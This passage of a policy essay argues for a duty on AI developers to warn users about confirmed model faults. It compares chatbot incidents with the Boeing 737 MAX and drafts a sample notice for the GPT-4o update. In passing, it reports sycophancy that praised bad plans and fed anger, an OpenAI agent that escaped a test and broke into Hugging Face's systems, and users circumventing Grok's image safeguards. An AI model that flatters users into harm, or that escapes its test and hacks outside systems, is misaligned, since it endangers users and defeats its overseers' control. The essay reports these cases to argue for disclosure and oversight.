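1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Since merely possessing such material can be a crime, the tool sends those reporters to the proper authorities instead.
2. The reporter fills in six required fields, and up to 30 in all.
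3. The tool produces a report in a standard format that other software can read, and suggests who should get it.
4. The reporter keeps the report or sends it to any number of developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

The last step is meant to help other developers whose models have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, so someone who finds a flaw in five companies' models has to fill in five forms. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centers that sort reports by tag. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for instance, and a government agency to those about cybersecurity. Developers would benefit from subscribing to reports about behaviors as well as about their own models. For example, a "sycophancy" tag on a report about GPT-4o could have brought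 it to a rival that was also training on users' thumbs-up ratings but did not subscribe to reports about GPT-4o.

These proposals depend on developers' goodwill, because a developer that receives a report has no obligation to answer it or tell its users. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Near misses

The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, another Lion Air crew had a near miss and landed safely, but left the most useful details out of the maintenance log. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses and banking rules treat them as data for managing risk.

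AI has no widely used equivalent, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two large public databases that don't even define incidents the same way. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" in its definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, counts only actual harm as an incident and records anything that could plausibly lead to an incident as a hazard.

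If the pharmacy's customer phones a pharmacist before taking two tablets, she has had a near miss. She may be the only person who knows, because the chatbot's records would show an ordinary conversation. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share could well be higher for bad advice, because it doesn't cause a server crash that a monitor would detect.

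Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. Sidhu and colleagues note that this would burden both the companies and the officials who read the reports, though monthly totals would avoid most of that work.

Reporting near misses to officials doesn't inform users. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of national arrangements, checks whether each country's reporting covers near misses and whether the country has formal arrangements to share incident information among institutions or notify the public. A country could therefore pass both checks while sharing information only among institutions.

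### Does an unknown behavior deserve more leniency?

Boeing designed MCAS and left it out of the manual. Nobody has shown that OpenAI set out to make GPT-4o flatter people. It seems right to judge OpenAI less harshly for the release itself, since a company can't disclose a behavior it hasn't noticed, and careful testing can miss rare ones. (OpenAI's case is weaker than that, because its specialists had doubts before the launch.)

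The duty to warn arises instead because the company knows of a danger and its users don't. It doesn't matter to the pharmacy's customer whether an employee wrote a bad instruction or the model learned the behavior in training.

The fault's origin affects what a company can put in the notice. Boeing could have described MCAS in full on the day of the crash. A developer that has just discovered a behavior may need several days to learn when it occurs, and will have to admit it doesn't know the cause. A court or regulator might also reasonably impose a larger penalty on a company that concealed the fault.

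It is also hard to say which behaviors count as designed. Florida describes sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The Miami Herald reports that the state accuses OpenAI of engineering ChatGPT to keep people talking by agreeing with them. OpenAI chose to reward answers that users liked, but in its published account it treats the flattery as a mistake. If the duty to warn depended on whether a behavior was designed, users could wait years for a warning while a court decided.

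The best argument for leniency is that companies that look hard for faults will find more of them, and if regulators punish every discovery, companies will look less. That is a good reason to reduce the penalty when a company discloses a fault promptly, however the fault arose. Boeing would have earned no reduction for the AOA Disagree alert, because it knew about the fault for over a year before telling airlines.

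### What if the company only half knows?

Companies can reply that they rarely learn of a behavior at one clear moment. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's testers thought the new model felt wrong, while users in the A/B test preferred it. Two sensible employees could have read the same conversations and disagreed about whether there was a problem.

People often disagree about how serious a behavior is or what caused it, but engineers can usually settle whether it happens. In a hypothetical test, engineers show 200 bad business plans to both versions of a model. The old version praises 20 of them and the new one praises 90. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the engineers know that the model has changed, even though they don't know why or whether anyone will lose money. The company now has enough evidence to tell users what it has seen.

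This doesn't work for every behavior. A very rare fault may not show up in 200 tries or even 20,000. People also disagree about whether some behaviors are faults. For example, many users loved the warmth in GPT-4o that worried others. In such cases a company could publish its results and say that it is still investigating, without messaging every user.

### Would people ignore the warnings?

The FAA worried that an unfamiliar name would confuse pilots, who read safety notices as part of their job. Chatbot users have far less patience for such notices. Sidhu and colleagues raise the problem of alert fatigue among staff who monitor AI systems, and users would probably suffer from it too.

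The number of notices each user gets depends on whom the developer notifies. Suppose a developer confirms 50 faults in a year, of which five could cause serious harm, and each of those five reaches 1% of users. If the developer tells every user about every fault, each user gets about one notice a week. If it notifies only the users each serious fault reaches, the average user gets one notice every 20 years. The developer can list the other 45 faults in a public log, which researchers and rival developers would read even if nobody else did.

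By this reasoning, the permanent on-screen warning is the weakest of the attorneys general's requests. Users see the same sentence every day, so they can't learn from it that an update has made the model worse.

The software that identifies exposed users will make mistakes, but a mistaken notice takes only a minute to read, and it can say that the recipient may not have been exposed.

### Would notices teach misuse or invite lawsuits?

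Telling users that a chatbot flatters people carries little risk of misuse, but a notice that revealed which phrase makes a model explain how to build a weapon could help someone do serious harm. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason their tool doesn't store reports.

A company can usually warn users about a behavior without explaining how to reproduce it. It can tell customers to stop using a feature or check their accounts, and send the technical details only to other developers and the authorities until it has a fix. But it needs a deadline for telling the public, or it could cite the risk of misuse to stay silent indefinitely. With Grok's image tool, people were already sharing instructions for getting around the limits, so secrecy protected nobody. The people in the photographs were among those who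 most needed a warning, and many of them may never have used Grok.

Companies have good reason to fear lawsuits. Of the three AI companies, OpenAI published the frankest account, and the attorneys general cited it in their letter as an admission that sycophancy can endanger people's mental health. Florida quotes an earlier OpenAI statement in its complaint. The Innovation Attorney's newsletter article *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* argues that the states see the update and rollback as a possible violation of consumer law. Lawyers at other companies could easily conclude that OpenAI should have disclosed less.

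Telling users less is also risky, because investigators can demand the internal records. According to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, Florida's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. OpenAI would find the accusation easier to rebut if it had sent users a full notice in April 2025.

Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk of being candid with users. US federal courts don't treat a later safety improvement as proof that the original product was defective. Congress or the states could give prompt notices to users the same protection, while leaving the company's internal records open to injured people. If the protection covered those records too, a company could shield the worst evidence by mentioning it in a notice.

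### Can officials act before anyone knows the cause?

After an OpenAI agent escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop that kind of hacking test until it could show that it had them under control. Their August 3 letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) relies mostly on press reports and Hugging Face's interim findings. This nonbinding demand concerned testing inside the company, but it shows why it is hard to decide when to compel a recall. Stopping the tests might prevent another escape, but it might also leave OpenAI knowing less about how dangerous its models are.

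An early order about a chatbot could go wrong in a similar way. If a regulator had ordered OpenAI in April 2025 to restore the previous GPT-4o, the order would have required a version that was also too flattering.

Waiting until the cause is known can be worse than acting early. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX long before investigators had finished, and US vehicle regulators can conclude that a defect exists from failures alone, without knowing their cause. The sensible compromise is a short order that limits users' exposure, such as taking one feature offline for 14 days. The company could end the order sooner by showing that the feature is safe, and the regulator would need new evidence to extend it.

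### Where the aircraft comparison fails

Pilots train for years and practice emergencies in simulators, while most ChatGPT users have had no training, and some are children or people in crisis. Even professional crews struggled to use what Boeing and the FAA had told them, so a chatbot developer should rely on warnings less than Boeing did and remove the fault whenever it can.

Boeing also had few customers to reach, and airlines knew where each of the few hundred MAX aircraft was and who was flying it. By contrast, OpenAI says more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. But Boeing had to rely on airlines to pass its messages to pilots, while OpenAI can directly notify most of the people it needs to reach.

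Chatbots are much faster to repair than aircraft. Replacing the GPT-4o update took about a day, while the MAX was grounded for 20 months. In December 2018, the FAA could at least argue that keeping the MAX in service avoided a long and costly disruption, but a developer with a safer version ready to restore has no comparable excuse.

The biggest difference between aircraft and chatbots is that everyone notices a plane crash. Independent investigators recover the flight recorder and publish what they find. When a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking medication, the harm may happen weeks later and in private, and it's possible that nobody will connect it to the conversation. A rule that applies only after a visible disaster did not work well for aircraft, and it will therefore work far worse for chatbots.

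### A notice for the GPT-4o update

By May 2, 2025, when it published its longer account, OpenAI knew enough to send something like this:

> Please recheck advice you got from ChatGPT between April 24 and 29. An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT too quick to agree with people. It sometimes praised bad ideas, supported mistaken beliefs, fed people's anger or urged them to act on impulse. This could have happened in any conversation with GPT-4o on those dates. ChatGPT's memory feature may have made it worse. Look for replies that praised your plan without mentioning any risks, or took your side against someone after hearing only your account. If you stopped or changed a medicine, speak to a doctor or pharmacist today. Before acting on advice about money, work or a relationship, talk it over with someone you trust. Don't rely on ChatGPT to check its own advice. We have gone back to an earlier version,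 which may still be too agreeable. We are still studying the cause. We don't know how many people this affected or whether it led to serious harm.

Most people could read this in under a minute. OpenAI could have shown everyone only the opening line, with the rest a tap away.

OpenAI could also have sent a shorter version on April 28, when the rollback began, without the sentence about memory. The advice about medicines was the urgent part and didn't depend on the cause. OpenAI's lawyers would probably have objected most to the admission that the restored version might still be too agreeable. Users needed that admission because many would otherwise have assumed the problem was over.

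### Suspicion, confirmed behavior or harm?

A legal duty needs a trigger, and the date can vary by years depending on which one lawmakers choose.

| Episode | First known grounds for suspicion | Behavior confirmed | Serious harm known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Late 2012, when a test pilot failed to recover in a simulator | Early November 2018, from flight 610's data | October 29, 2018, when 189 people died |
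| Sydney | November 23, 2022, from a forum complaint | Mid-February 2023 | None known |
| GPT-4o update | Before April 24, 2025, from testers' doubts | April 27, 2025 | None publicly linked to the update |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Unclear | Morning of July 8, 2025 | None known |

If the duty to warn had applied only after serious harm, nobody would have had to warn the users of any of the three chatbots, and Boeing would have had to warn pilots only after the first crash. Serious harm is still useful as a backup trigger, because a death can reveal a fault that the company overlooked.

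Warning users as soon as a company suspects a fault could prevent harm, but suspicion is a poor reason to message millions of people. Under that rule, Microsoft would have had to warn users because of one forum post that nobody had checked. Companies might also discourage testers from voicing vague doubts if every doubt led to a public warning. Suspicion is a good reason to require a company to investigate and keep the records, with a deadline so that it can't put off a conclusion indefinitely.

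The best time to tell users about a behavior is when engineers have confirmed it. They can usually do this within days, often before the behavior causes harm, and confirming it doesn't require agreement about the cause or who was to blame.

A compulsory recall should require more than that, because it can take away a service people depend on. It should apply only when the behavior could cause grave or permanent harm and the company has failed to end people's exposure within a short, fixed time. OpenAI would not have needed an order to withdraw the April update, since it began the rollback the day after confirming the problem, but it would have owed its users a notice. Microsoft's cap on conversation length would probably have made a compulsory recall of Sydney unnecessary.

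Grok's image tool is the strongest case for making a recall compulsory. By January 2026, X knew that people were using it to undress real people, including children, and X's restrictions did not reliably stop them. An order to disable editing photos of people until the safeguards worked would have left the rest of Grok running.
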